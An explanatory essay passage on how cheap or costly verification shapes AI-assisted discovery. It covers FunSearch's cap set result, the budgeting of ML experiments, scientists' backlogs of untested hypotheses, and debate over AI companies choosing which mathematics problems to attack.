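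One test of FunSearch was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest collection of points in a certain grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions the best known collection had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. Only four of 140 runs succeeded. At that rate, 24 runs give about an even chance of at least one success. Running the search many times was practical because a computer can easily count the points and confirm that no three are in a line.

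### When experiments have to decide

Most scientific hypotheses can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. Machine learning is an intermediate case, since a researcher can measure whether a new training method works, but each test requires training a model. An AI system with $5,000 to look for a better training method could test 50 ideas if each test cost $100 in computing.

If one idea in 1,000 is an improvement, a system that tests 50 ideas at random has about a 5% chance of testing at least one improvement. If it selects ideas well enough that one in 20 of those it tests is an improvement, the chance rises to 92%.

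Because each test costs $100, the system has to choose its experiments well instead of trying everything. If tests cost one cent each, $5,000 would pay for 500,000 of them, and the system could do without such judgement.

Training runs are also a less reliable test than Lean's proof checks, because their results vary by chance. Even if none of the 50 ideas is an improvement, the one with the highest score may well look like one. Outside mathematics, it is therefore very important to repeat the most promising tests before relying on their results.

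### A growing line of untested ideas

Testing may already be what limits progress in laboratory science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, surveyed more than 600 scientists and analysed 15 million interactions with Gemini. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent checking AI output, and a shift towards safer questions.

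These are scientists' impressions, and a backlog can consist largely of bad ideas. But the pattern makes sense, because AI speeds up reading, coding and analysis much more than it speeds up growing cells or following patients. Ideas therefore arrive faster than anyone can test them.

A laboratory with a backlog may test fewer weak hypotheses even if AI proposes more of them. Suppose a laboratory has ten new hypotheses a month, eight likely and two weak, and can test nine. If it tests the likeliest first, it tests one of the weak ones. If AI doubles the supply to 16 likely hypotheses and four weak ones, the laboratory will test nine likely ones and no weak ones. More varied AI models would not solve this unless the laboratory also changed how it chooses what to test.

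In most fields, whoever pays for the experiments will therefore have to decide which ideas get tested. Funders could ask AI systems to sort the backlog, but the AI judges that Bao and colleagues tested were too lenient to help much.

In mathematics, AI companies now make many of these decisions. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, compares the objection to the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked for his strange new identities. Aaronson is right that exploration should not need a field's permission. Few experts would have asked for a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, because most believed there was none.

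A better objection to how the companies explore is that other mathematicians cannot see which approaches failed on the thousands of unsolved problems, and may waste time repeating them. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the October proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. OpenAI could publish its failed attempts without giving up credit for its successes.

An attempt at a mathematical problem may cost only a few hundred dollars, so mathematicians who disagree with a company's choice of problems can try others. Doctors who think a hospital is testing the wrong treatment can't easily test another, because they would need patients, staff and often years of funding.
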